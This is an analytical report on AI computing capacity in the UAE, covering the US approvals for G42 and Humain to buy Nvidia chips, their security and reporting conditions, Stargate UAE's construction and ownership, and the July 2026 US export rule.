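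Most AWS customers restored their operations in other regions, from backups or from data that they could still reach. This is an advantage of renting from a global company, because a developer that loses its own chips has no other capacity to move to. But UAE law requires companies to store and process health data inside the country unless the government authorizes an exception. G42's health company, M42, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024. Such a customer can spread its data among several sites in the UAE, but it needs authorization to move the data abroad, even during a drone attack.

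Oracle has run a cloud region in Dubai since 2020 and one in Abu Dhabi since 2021. It has a larger role as a partner in Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. Google has had a smaller presence in the UAE because it opened its first two Gulf cloud regions in Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

### What a local developer can rent

Most customers in the UAE who rent AI computing pay to use a model that somebody else has trained. Running a finished model to answer questions or do other work is called inference. A developer training a large model instead needs thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them, reserved for weeks or months.

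Microsoft built its UAE capacity for inference. CSIS says this of the three Khazna sites, and it is consistent with what Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2024. He said the company was not "selling raw GPUs [AI chips] for other people to train" and was turning that business away because demand for inference was so high. A year later, Microsoft said its UAE chips provided access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, and ran applications such as its Copilot assistant. It also estimated that 59.4% of people in the UAE used generative AI, the highest share in the world, and said its challenge there was keeping up with demand. A local developer that wanted several thousand chips would be competing with all those users for capacity.

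Microsoft may be relaxing its position as it adds capacity. Gulf News' *Microsoft ramps up $15.2b UAE investment to supercharge AI growth* lists "large-scale model training" among the uses the new systems will support. That describes what the machines can do, but leaves open whether Microsoft would lease a large block of them to a company like G42.

Even if Microsoft had been willing to provide chips for a frontier training run in 2025, it would have had few to spare. Training a model on the scale of the strongest current ones takes roughly 10^26 arithmetic operations. All 81,900 A100-equivalents would need nearly four months to do this at 40% of their rated speed, a reasonable rate for a large run. The September GB300s alone would need about five months. Either way, Microsoft would have to take the chips away from its other customers for the whole period, and using all of them would also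 mean coordinating several generations of hardware, possibly across different sites. With 100,000 Blackwell chips in the new Khazna buildings, the same run would take less than two weeks, so it would then depend on Microsoft's willingness and the US government's conditions.

Those conditions would restrict this kind of customer most, if Microsoft and G42 apply the checks on frontier training that G42's documents describe. Checking what a customer is doing could be difficult, however, because Core42, G42's cloud unit, has added encryption to Azure to stop foreign governments from reading Emirati data they obtain under their own laws. The encryption protects medical records from American subpoenas, but it could also keep American inspectors from seeing what a customer is training. An operator can still see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, so a frontier-scale run would be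 difficult to hide. A smaller run, such as one that adapts an existing model for surveillance, would be much easier to miss.

Neither Microsoft nor CSIS describes a large training run by an Emirati developer on this capacity. One may still have happened, since cloud companies have little reason to publicize what their customers do. The nearest published example is a much more modest project at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi, which gives partner organizations grants of Azure computing time. The lab has worked with researchers to train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Microsoft does not say how large the models are, or whether the chips that trained them were in the UAE.

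## The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the Trump administration first allowed G42 and Humain to buy advanced Nvidia chips of their own. The U.S. Department of Commerce said each company could purchase "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". G42 had obtained earlier licences for Nvidia chips under President Biden, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

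Hawkins, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, takes "equivalent" to mean equivalent computing power. If so, a company that later chose the more powerful Rubin chips could buy fewer of them. The draft quota of May 2025 would have counted chips rather than computing power. The Commerce Department has not published a conversion between chip models.

### One GPU or two

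Strictly, a GB300 is a module that joins one ordinary processor to two Blackwell Ultra GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the AI arithmetic), but people in the industry also use the name for a single GPU. The approval could therefore cover 35,000 or 70,000 GPUs per company.

The lower number is almost certainly right, because the Commerce Department counted "Blackwell chips" and Blackwell is a generation of GPUs. Analysts also count each GPU as a chip. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kW, and that server holds 72 GPUs but only 36 modules.

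The power estimates are also consistent with counting the chips as GPUs rather than modules. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 chips are enough to fill a 100 MW data center. At TrendForce's figure, the servers for 35,000 GPUs would need 68 MW, leaving a reasonable 32 MW for cooling and other overhead. The servers for 35,000 modules would need 136 MW, which exceeds the data center's capacity.

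| Per company | If a GB300 is one GPU | If a GB300 is a two-GPU module |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per GPU | about 88,000 | 175,000 |
| Power for the servers | 68 MW | 136 MW |
| Share of G42's draft quota for one year | 35% | 70% |

*US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*, from Middle East AI News, doesn't support the higher reading, because its figure of 70,000 chips combines the two companies' allowances.

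At CSIS's prices, 35,000 chips would cost between $1.4 billion and $1.7 billion. That many chips would be almost twice the 18,000 GB300s in Humain's first order, but only 6% of the 600,000 in its later three-year plan. Talal Al Kaissi, G42's main negotiator with the Commerce Department, said the Abu Dhabi campus was "going to require a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

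### What the companies had to accept

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department has not published. In its announcement, the department said BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, so some terms may still have been open. Hawkins's sources would not describe them either.

Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, praised the department for replacing the Diffusion Rule's national caps with confidential, case-by-case requirements that she called more stringent (*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics). Outsiders cannot check this because the requirements are not public. The Middle East Institute, which supported the sales, asked the department to publish the requirements so that other buyers and investors would know what standard to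 meet.

Most of what is known about G42's controls comes from G42. G42 (2025) said it would run the chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical controls and procedures that it said was approved under Commerce Department guidelines. A later G42 announcement lists physical and electronic access controls, staff screening, continuous logging, and separation of the regulated systems, but does not name any nationality that G42 must keep out. Georgia Adamson, a policy researcher who had visited a data center in the UAE, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that many data centers there barred Chinese nationals from entering. Her remark came before the approvals, so such a ban may not be a term of G42's licence.

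Rules on who may rent the chips matter more, because customers can use them remotely. According to Just Security, US export licences limited China's ability to use Emirati data centers remotely. The exact limits are not public, so it is unclear how they would apply to, for example, a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. Hawkins's sources said the broader agreements with both countries included terms against diverting technology to adversaries. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

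Even less is known about what the companies must report. Adamson said earlier US licences had required regular reports on how buyers used their chips, and it would be surprising if these required less.

In February 2026, G42 announced an additional system, the Assurance Compute Framework, to show where its American chips were and who was authorized to use them. G42 also planned to track the work done on the chips cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the framework could give American policymakers "total transparency". But he also called it a voluntary pilot (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*), so it was probably not a condition of the November approval.

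The UAE Embassy describes G42's tracking of every workload in the present tense, but G42 wrote only that it "intends" to deploy it. After the two governments met on March 26, the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

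No published condition limits the size or type of model that G42 or Humain may train. The closest comparison is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a Saudi university whose Shaheen III supercomputer uses chips under a US licence. That licence required controls on AI models and screening of what researchers use the machine for, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026) by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. The firm discloses that it is KAUST's security consultant, approved by the US Commerce Department, and that members of its team helped design G42's environment. It has an interest in praising both, but it is also well placed to know what KAUST's licence required.

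The US government negotiated conditions for KAUST and G42 individually, so KAUST's terms may not apply to G42, let alone to Humain. Even if similar terms do apply, they would require a review of each model but would not ban training large ones. KAUST's researchers have used Shaheen III for Arabic-language AI.

The Commerce Department promised ongoing monitoring of compliance with the approvals' conditions, but its Bureau of Industry and Security lost 19% of its staff between 2024 and April 2026, according to Transport Topics. A larger budget was meant to pay for hundreds of new enforcement posts. But Alvarez & Marsal concede that verifying use at scale is "only partially solved", because inspecting customers' inputs and outputs conflicts with their confidentiality.

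### When the chips arrived

Humain received its first chips within six weeks of the approval. On December 29, 2025, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote on LinkedIn that the first shipment had arrived and that his team would have everything running before the new year. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reproduced his photograph of the delivery, but Amin did not say how many chips had arrived. Earlier that month, Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* had called the American approval preliminary and said an export licence was on its way, so the November announcement may have come before the final paperwork. Just Security later confirmed that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December and relayed reports that Saudi government services were using them.

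G42 waited much longer. On May 6, 2026, Adamson told a conference in Washington that the US government had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to the UAE and that none had arrived (Bhakta, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*, 2026). Two days later, the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the delivery of a "first batch" and said more were coming (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). The chips may have arrived between the two statements, or Adamson may not have heard about a delivery that had not been announced. Her statement was about the UAE, so it does not conflict with Humain's December shipment.

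The ambassador gave no quantity and, in the remarks The National quotes, did not name the recipient. Just Security identifies the recipient as G42 and says this was the only batch to reach the company before July 2026, when a new US rule let it import chips without a licence. Microsoft already had thousands of advanced Nvidia chips in the country, so this batch cannot have been the first there.

Neither company has said how many of its 35,000 approved chips it has received. In September 2026, Humain's 1.1 MW Nvidia cloud could hold fewer than 500 chips, a small part of the company's allowance, though Humain may have had others in storage or running elsewhere.

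### Why G42 waited longer

Bloomberg reported in April that nearly a fifth of BIS's rulemaking and licensing staff had left. It also reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often wanted the final word. BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than the year before. From late February, the Iran war also took up senior officials' time. A person familiar with the bureau called the account of Lutnick's involvement false, denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed part of the drop in licences processed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

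Even if Bloomberg's sources were right that the office was slow, that does not explain why Humain waited 40 days and G42 waited 170 days after approvals announced on the same day. Humain's first shipment may have been small and therefore easier to arrange. The war that disrupted Gulf ports began on February 28, after G42 had already waited more than three months.

Security concerns are a more likely explanation. Just Security writes that the State Department hinted at continuing worries about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. The timing also fits. G42 announced its extra monitoring in February, the US government promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" in March, and the first delivery became public in May. The US government seems to have wanted more assurance before allowing the shipments, but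 no official has said so.

Just Security also notes that the November approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chair, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Just Security doesn't show that the purchase affected the approvals but expects the connection to keep chip sales to the UAE under political scrutiny.

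Emirati officials stayed positive in public. In November, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) described the Abu Dhabi campus as on schedule. In March, during the war, Al Otaiba wrote that the UAE's investments in the United States would stay on track. By early summer, according to Just Security, Emirati leaders were expressing growing frustration with Washington.

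In March, David Sacks dismissed the worry about China as "bogus". He argued that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centers if they were serving China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). This argument is weak because the data centers that Iran is known to have hit in the UAE belonged to Amazon, and an attack on Amazon is not evidence about who might rent chips from G42.

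### Who gets to use them

G42 said it would use the 35,000 chips to process data for hyperscalers, developers of AI agents, and customers in energy, health care and geospatial analysis, according to Semafor. In its press release, G42 linked the approval most directly to Stargate UAE, the cluster it is building for OpenAI. Neither account mentions training G42's own models.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the chips at that site as probably owned by G42 and used by OpenAI. At TrendForce's figure, the first 200 MW there would need about 100,000 GB300s, nearly three times G42's entire allowance. If the whole allowance went there, G42 would own the chips and earn rent from them, but the approval would add almost nothing to the local share. G42 could still keep some chips for its own use, and it has not published how it will divide them.

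Humain's stated plans included more local work. Saudi Gazette listed HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot built on the company's ALLaM model, among the projects that its partnership with Nvidia would support, and Al Majalla wrote that Riyadh wanted the processors to help it develop an Arabic language model. But Humain announced its xAI and Amazon projects in the week of the approval, according to Fortune (2025). At 2 kW per chip, the 500 MW xAI site alone would need 250,000 chips, far more than the 35,000 Humain was allowed. Any of those 35,000 that went to either project would not be available for ALLaM.

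Humain's expansion plan of October 2026 reserves 50 of its 84 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National. The plan's 27,000 chips (6,000 Blackwell and 21,000 Rubin) are within the allowance of 35,000 if the Commerce Department counts individual chips. But if the department measures computing power, the plan would exceed the allowance once each Rubin chip counted as more than about 1.4 GB300s, even without the chips Humain received in December. Humain would then need another licence for whatever part of the order it wanted to install in Saudi Arabia.

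## Stargate UAE: a one-gigawatt cluster built by G42 for OpenAI and others

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster under construction on the edge of Abu Dhabi, and the project that G42 linked most closely to its 35,000 chips. It is the first part of the 5 GW campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. A week later, G42 announced the cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the American networking equipment maker Cisco.

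According to the partners' joint release, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (SoftBank, 2025), G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia will supply GB300 systems, and Cisco will provide the network and its security. The release doesn't specify a task for SoftBank, which may be listed only because it is OpenAI's partner in the American Stargate venture. South Korea has also joined, according to *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026), but the article doesn't specify what it will contribute.

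| Layer or role | Who | How firmly known |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | G42, through its subsidiary Khazna | stated by the partners |
| Supply of chips | Nvidia | stated by the partners |
| Ownership of chips | probably G42, possibly Oracle | estimate by Epoch AI |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | stated, but not who does what |
| Network and security | Cisco | stated by the partners |
| Use | OpenAI, perhaps with others | stated, but not how much |

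At Abilene, Oracle supplies the computing and OpenAI uses it. The same arrangement would make sense in Abu Dhabi, because Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said in the release that Stargate combines Oracle's cloud with "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure". Oracle would then control access to the chips, and OpenAI would decide what to run on them. Khazna would probably manage the power and cooling, though the release doesn't mention this.

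However OpenAI and Oracle divide the work of operating the cluster, both are American, and G42 is not an operator. This fits Commerce Secretary Lutnick's promise that American companies would run the campus's data centers. G42 could therefore own every chip in the cluster and still have no say over how they are used until a contract ends.

### Who owns the chips, and who pays

The joint release doesn't say who will buy the chips. Epoch AI estimates that G42 is the probable owner, but it also mentions reported export agreements that would let "G42 and/or Oracle" acquire 100,000 chips a year, so Oracle is also a possible buyer.

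Emirati statements suggest that G42 will own at least some of the chips. Two weeks after the American approval, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, cited the 35,000 chips to show how fast the project was moving (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). He said the country had only a "couple of thousand" chips at the time. Microsoft alone had at least 6,800 there, so he may have been counting only G42's or only the newest models.

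G42's allowance of 35,000 chips would fill between a third and a half of the 200 MW first phase. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites TrendForce's estimate of 100,000 chips for that phase, which assumes that all the power goes to the servers. If the 200 MW also has to cover cooling and other overhead, Just Security's ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 MW gives 70,000 chips.

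The rest could come from Oracle, which was among the first American companies to get licences for the UAE, or from G42 under the July 2026 rule. Ownership may well be mixed.

Local developers would be better off in the short run if Oracle owned the chips, because G42 could then use its own 35,000 for other things, such as training models. Any chips G42 put into Stargate would probably be several years old when OpenAI's contract ended.

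The same could have happened on a larger scale under the draft quota. One-fifth of a 5 GW campus is 1 GW, the size of Stargate UAE. If G42 owned the whole cluster, its chips could have filled the entire Emirati fifth even though an American company was using them.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, says in *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026) that the company also has licences to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, and from Cerebras, a Californian company that G42 backed as a start-up. He gave no quantities. If OpenAI ends up with most of the Nvidia chips, G42 may have to do more of its own work on AMD and Cerebras chips.

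Reuters puts the cost of the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said "more than $30 billion" in January 2026 when describing a campus "larger than Monaco", which sounds like the full 5 GW. Either he didn't mean the whole campus or his figure is far too low, because Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for the first gigawatt alone. At that rate, the whole campus would cost about $190 billion. The $30 billion must include most of the chips, because CSIS put the chips for one gigawatt at $20 billion to $24 billion. According to Cabral, the forecast in spring 2025 was in the $20 billion range.

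The partners have not published how they will divide that bill. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and the other by the UAE in Stargate's American data centers. If G42 also pays for the Abu Dhabi chips, Emirati money will finance OpenAI's computing in both countries.

### How much of the cluster is OpenAI's

OpenAI has not published the capacity, length or price of its contract. Descriptions of the project suggest that it will use most, and perhaps all, of the cluster. G42 wrote that it was building the cluster "for OpenAI", and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi would be bigger than Monaco*, citing a Bloomberg report, described OpenAI as "a primary anchor tenant" of the 5 GW campus. An anchor tenant is a large early customer whose lease helps a developer raise money and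 attract other tenants, so the phrase implies that the campus will have other tenants, but not necessarily in the first gigawatt.

Ellison, by contrast, said the platform would let "every UAE government agency and commercial institution" connect their data to the most advanced AI models. He was promising access to models, although Reuters later paraphrased him as saying the finished cluster would have enough capacity to connect all those institutions. That promise could be kept even if OpenAI held all of the cluster's capacity, because a ministry that sends its documents to an OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's customer and gets answers, not chips for training a model of its own.

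He also called the project a new standard for "digital sovereignty". The term is accurate if it means that Emirati data stays in the country, but less so if it means that the UAE controls the models, since OpenAI would still decide how they behave and when to withdraw them.

OpenAI similarly promised the public that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people across the country "the ability to access" its technology. The announcement doesn't mention free subscriptions or set aside any computing power for residents.

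Domestic demand is unlikely to fill a gigawatt. The UAE has about 11 million people, so 500,000 Blackwell chips would be one for every 22 residents, and a single chip can serve many users at once. The government is trying to increase demand. In April 2026 it set a goal of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so they use more computing than a chatbot. Even so, most of the cluster's work would probably have to come from abroad.

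In October 2026, G42's chief, Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42 has named no overseas customers and given no revenue forecast. It could resell OpenAI's models, running on OpenAI's share of the cluster, and take a margin, or it could keep part of the cluster and sell access to models it chooses or trains itself. G42 hasn't said which it intends, but only the second plan requires a local share.

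Al Olama's plan sounded more like the second. He said in January that the UAE wanted to offer other countries models they could train further and adapt, as an option that "does not look for profit". For that, Emirati institutions would need chips under their own control and probably a subsidy. This seems hard to reconcile with Xiao's export business, unless G42 sells to rich countries and the government pays for poor ones.

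OpenAI's share of the cluster is unpublished, as is any share for Oracle's other customers, G42 or the Emirati government. A tenth of the cluster is 100 MW, or about 50,000 Blackwell chips, which is more than the US government allowed G42 to buy in November 2025. If G42 has negotiated even that much for itself, Stargate UAE could be the largest source of computing for local developers. If it has negotiated nothing, the cluster gives them more models to rent but doesn't help them train their own.

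OpenAI's ties with Abu Dhabi have since expanded beyond the data center. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies, including some on using AI in the public sector. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The public-sector agreements support the narrower reading of Ellison's promise, in which Emirati agencies buy access to OpenAI's models. Owning shares in OpenAI, like MGX's stake in the American Stargate, would not by itself give investors computing time.

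### Training models or serving them

The partners mostly describe the cluster as a place for inference. In their joint release they promise "low latency inferencing", and G42 used almost the same words about the wider campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus would let American cloud companies offer "latency-friendly services". Latency, the delay between sending a request and getting an answer, matters to someone using a chatbot. No user is waiting during a training run, so training can happen far from users.

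The benefit of Abu Dhabi's lower latency would depend on the use. The Commerce Department and OpenAI both cite a radius of 2,000 miles, or about 3,200 km. A signal in an optical cable takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, compared with at least 110 from the east coast of the United States. The difference hardly matters when a chatbot takes several seconds to write its answer, but it matters more in a spoken conversation or when an agent makes hundreds of short requests in a row.

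OpenAI says that "up to half the world's population" lives within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi, and the Commerce Department says nearly half. Both figures look much too high, because a circle of that size excludes Indonesia, Bangladesh, most of Europe and almost all of China. Xiao puts the reach at nearly four billion people "from Singapore to Milan", but both cities are well outside the circle. The market is still very large, because the circle includes Pakistan and most of India.

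Xiao's view of the business also suggests a focus on inference. He told Bloomberg Television that "only a handful of large companies" would keep investing heavily in training infrastructure, while demand for inference "already far outstrips supply". A company that thinks this has a commercial reason to rent its chips to people who serve models and little reason to reserve them for training.

The cluster could also be used for training. The joint release, OpenAI's announcement and G42's statement neither mention nor exclude training at the site, and the same GB300 systems can handle both training and inference. The first phase alone could hold enough of them for a frontier-scale training run. OpenAI could switch part of the cluster between the two uses as demand changed, if its contracts and the chips' export conditions allowed it. G42 could do that only with chips it hadn't leased out.

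### The first 200 MW

The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) describes a cluster built in five phases, or 200 MW each if the phases are equal. By October 2025, Khazna had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times and had received the first cooling and other mechanical systems. Al Mubarak reported more than 5,000 workers on the site in December, and Xiao reported more than 7,000 in January, along with over 100 cranes working around the clock.

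The companies have kept to 2026 for the start of the first phase, but not to a date within the year. In January the expected date moved earlier, and by June, when TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) appeared, it was back near the end of the year.

| Date | Source | When the first 200 MW would start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | joint release, SoftBank | 2026 |
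| December 2025 | Al Mubarak, in Kamel | third quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Xiao, in Reddy | within a couple of months |
| June 2026 | TradeArabia | before the end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | G42, in EconoTimes | 2026, without a date |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | about December 1, 2026 |

Xiao's date was never very plausible, because he said in the same interview that the first advanced chips would also ship within a couple of months. At Abilene, the first building took months to become fully operational after its racks began arriving. The ambassador announced the first delivery in May.

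Epoch AI's page for the site, updated on November 23, 2026, gives its current power as 0 MW, but that figure may be out of date because the latest satellite image is from November 16, 2025. The image shows two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of other buildings. Epoch AI reached its December 2026 date by comparing the two buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, probably the one that Khazna is building for Microsoft. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman data center but were going up faster. The Ajman site is more than a year late and was also due in December 2026.

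As of December 5, 2026, none of the partners appears to have announced that the first phase is running. It could still open before the new year, perhaps with only part of the 200 MW in use. Running it also requires chips, and G42 has not said how many it has. If Oracle is bringing in chips under its own licences, the site could have many more than have been delivered to G42.

Epoch AI expects the first phase to provide the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, and the full gigawatt about two million. The later phases would therefore provide around 75% more computing power per megawatt than the first, presumably because they would use newer chips.

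The date for the full gigawatt is much less certain. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in October 2025 that he aimed to finish it within three years, or by late 2028. But Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*, reporting on G42's progress statement, says there was no confirmed timeline for anything after the first 200 MW. Xiao planned to go faster, adding 200 to 500 MW every quarter. At that pace, G42 could build the remaining 800 MW in six months to a year, and the other 4 GW in another two to five years.

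Epoch AI's median estimate for reaching the full gigawatt is January 2028. It assumes that eight more 100 MW buildings will each take about a year and a half to build, as the first two did, with starts staggered over several months from around December 2025. The estimate doesn't account for the Iran war, which began two months later, so it is probably too early.

### Power for the remainder

The U.S. Department of Commerce said the completed campus would use nuclear, solar and gas power, and the joint release lists the same three sources. Neither announcement specifies how much power each source will supply or which power stations will serve the later phases.

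Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, says the full 5 GW campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, which implies national demand of about 20 GW. The first 200 MW would then add only 1% to demand, and all of Stargate UAE about 5%. Those amounts look manageable for a country used to expanding its grid, but the campus's other 4 GW would add about 20% and be harder to absorb.

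The UAE's only nuclear power station, Barakah, has four reactors with a combined capacity of about 5.6 GW and produces roughly a quarter of the country's electricity. The finished campus would use about as much power as the entire station generates. Barakah already has customers, so the UAE would need new generation for most of the campus. Solar panels would need batteries or gas turbines as backup because the chips also run at night.

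The headline figures may also understate the load. Epoch AI counts Stargate UAE's 1,000 MW as IT power, which covers only computing equipment. If the partners count the same way, the cluster will need additional power for cooling, especially in Abu Dhabi's summer heat. With the overhead implied by Just Security's ratio, a gigawatt of servers would draw nearly 1.5 GW from the grid. If the partners' gigawatt includes cooling, the cluster would draw less from the grid but hold fewer chips.

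### The rest of the campus after the Iran war

Before the war, G42 was seeking American tenants for all the capacity beyond Stargate. Talal Al Kaissi, its negotiator with the Commerce Department, said in October 2025 that the company was in "deep discussions" with other US hyperscalers about the remaining 4 GW, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google, Microsoft and AMD among the companies in advanced talks. If OpenAI took the first gigawatt and hyperscalers took the other four, G42 would have no room for its own models on the campus it built, except for any capacity the tenants agreed to give back.

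Iran then began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Its attacks damaged Amazon's data centers in March 2026, and in April its armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of the supposed site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The cluster's location had not previously been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts US troops and has also come under attack.

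In September, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Straits Times that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the 5 GW campus. It cited six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Construction of the first phase would continue at the original site, with changes to protect it from air attack.

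Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and others, for the most sensitive data, inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. Three of the sources said the redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, along with equipment to jam their electronics. Blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling were also likely.

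G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, which could be true of the 200 MW under construction even if the UAE moves the other 4 GW. It added that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards, which is consistent with nearly everything in the Reuters report. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on the infrastructure. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

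Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable. The changes are unlikely to make the project cheaper, because each additional site needs its own substation, backup generators and guards, and excavating a mountain costs more than building on flat desert. But with several sites, some can be close to existing power stations, and a single attack would destroy less.

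Spreading the capacity across several sites could also affect who gets it. A company that wants a few hundred megawatts for inference could lease a whole site, and the distance to the other sites would matter little. A developer that wants tens of thousands of chips for one training run would find it harder to combine several sites than to use a single large one.

Reuters gives military data as an example of what the mountain facilities would hold, so they are the part of the redesign most likely to serve the Emirati state directly. Storing such data takes far less computing than training a model. If the UAE also wants to run AI on the data, it will need chips in those facilities that a government customer is allowed to use, and American suppliers may have their own conditions on military work.

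## The July 2026 US rule that names who may receive chips in the UAE

Since July 10, 2026, US export regulations have listed who can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needs one. The list covers the UAE's government agencies, two Emirati companies and eight American companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not limit the number of chips for the country or for any recipient, and did not divide them between Emirati and American buyers. The 2025 draft would have given G42 a fifth of an annual quota, and the November 2025 approval allowed it 35,000 chips. Under the July rule, a company on the list can import as many chips as it can pay for and Nvidia will supply. BIS writes in its Federal Register summary that this access will come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but no provision of the rule enforces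 that.

### A favored country that still needs licences

BIS removed the UAE from two country groups that face export restrictions, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology), and moved it into A:5, which consists mainly of NATO members and other US allies. The UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier countries agree on common restrictions, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in Gulf Times. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, is in A:5, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

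The rule mainly gives the UAE access to more licence exceptions, which have their own conditions. In its commentary *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs objects to press reports that described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as licence-free.

BIS had to write a special clause to keep the licence requirement for chips. It enforces the requirement only for countries on certain lists, and the UAE was on only one of them, D:4, so its removal would otherwise have ended the requirement for most buyers there. Under the clause, TII could in principle install a cluster in France without a licence but would need one for the same chips in Abu Dhabi. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) calls the UAE a "trusted node" in the American technology supply chain, but for chips, BIS has extended that trust only to the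 government and ten companies.

According to the law firm Covington, BIS bases the UAE licence requirement for the most powerful chips on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has otherwise stopped enforcing but never formally rescinded. If BIS deleted that text without replacing it, the UAE requirement for those chips would disappear too. Four days after the UAE rule took effect, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

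| Class | Who is on the list | How far the approval extends | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government | government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | not to state-owned companies, contractors or grantees | none |
| Emirati companies | G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | no other subsidiaries named | April 6, 2027 |
| US companies | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | to all their subsidiaries | none |

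The government agencies and the American companies also get a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers other sensitive equipment. BIS gives the example of thermal cameras, which a data center might need for security. G42 and Core42 don't have that exception.

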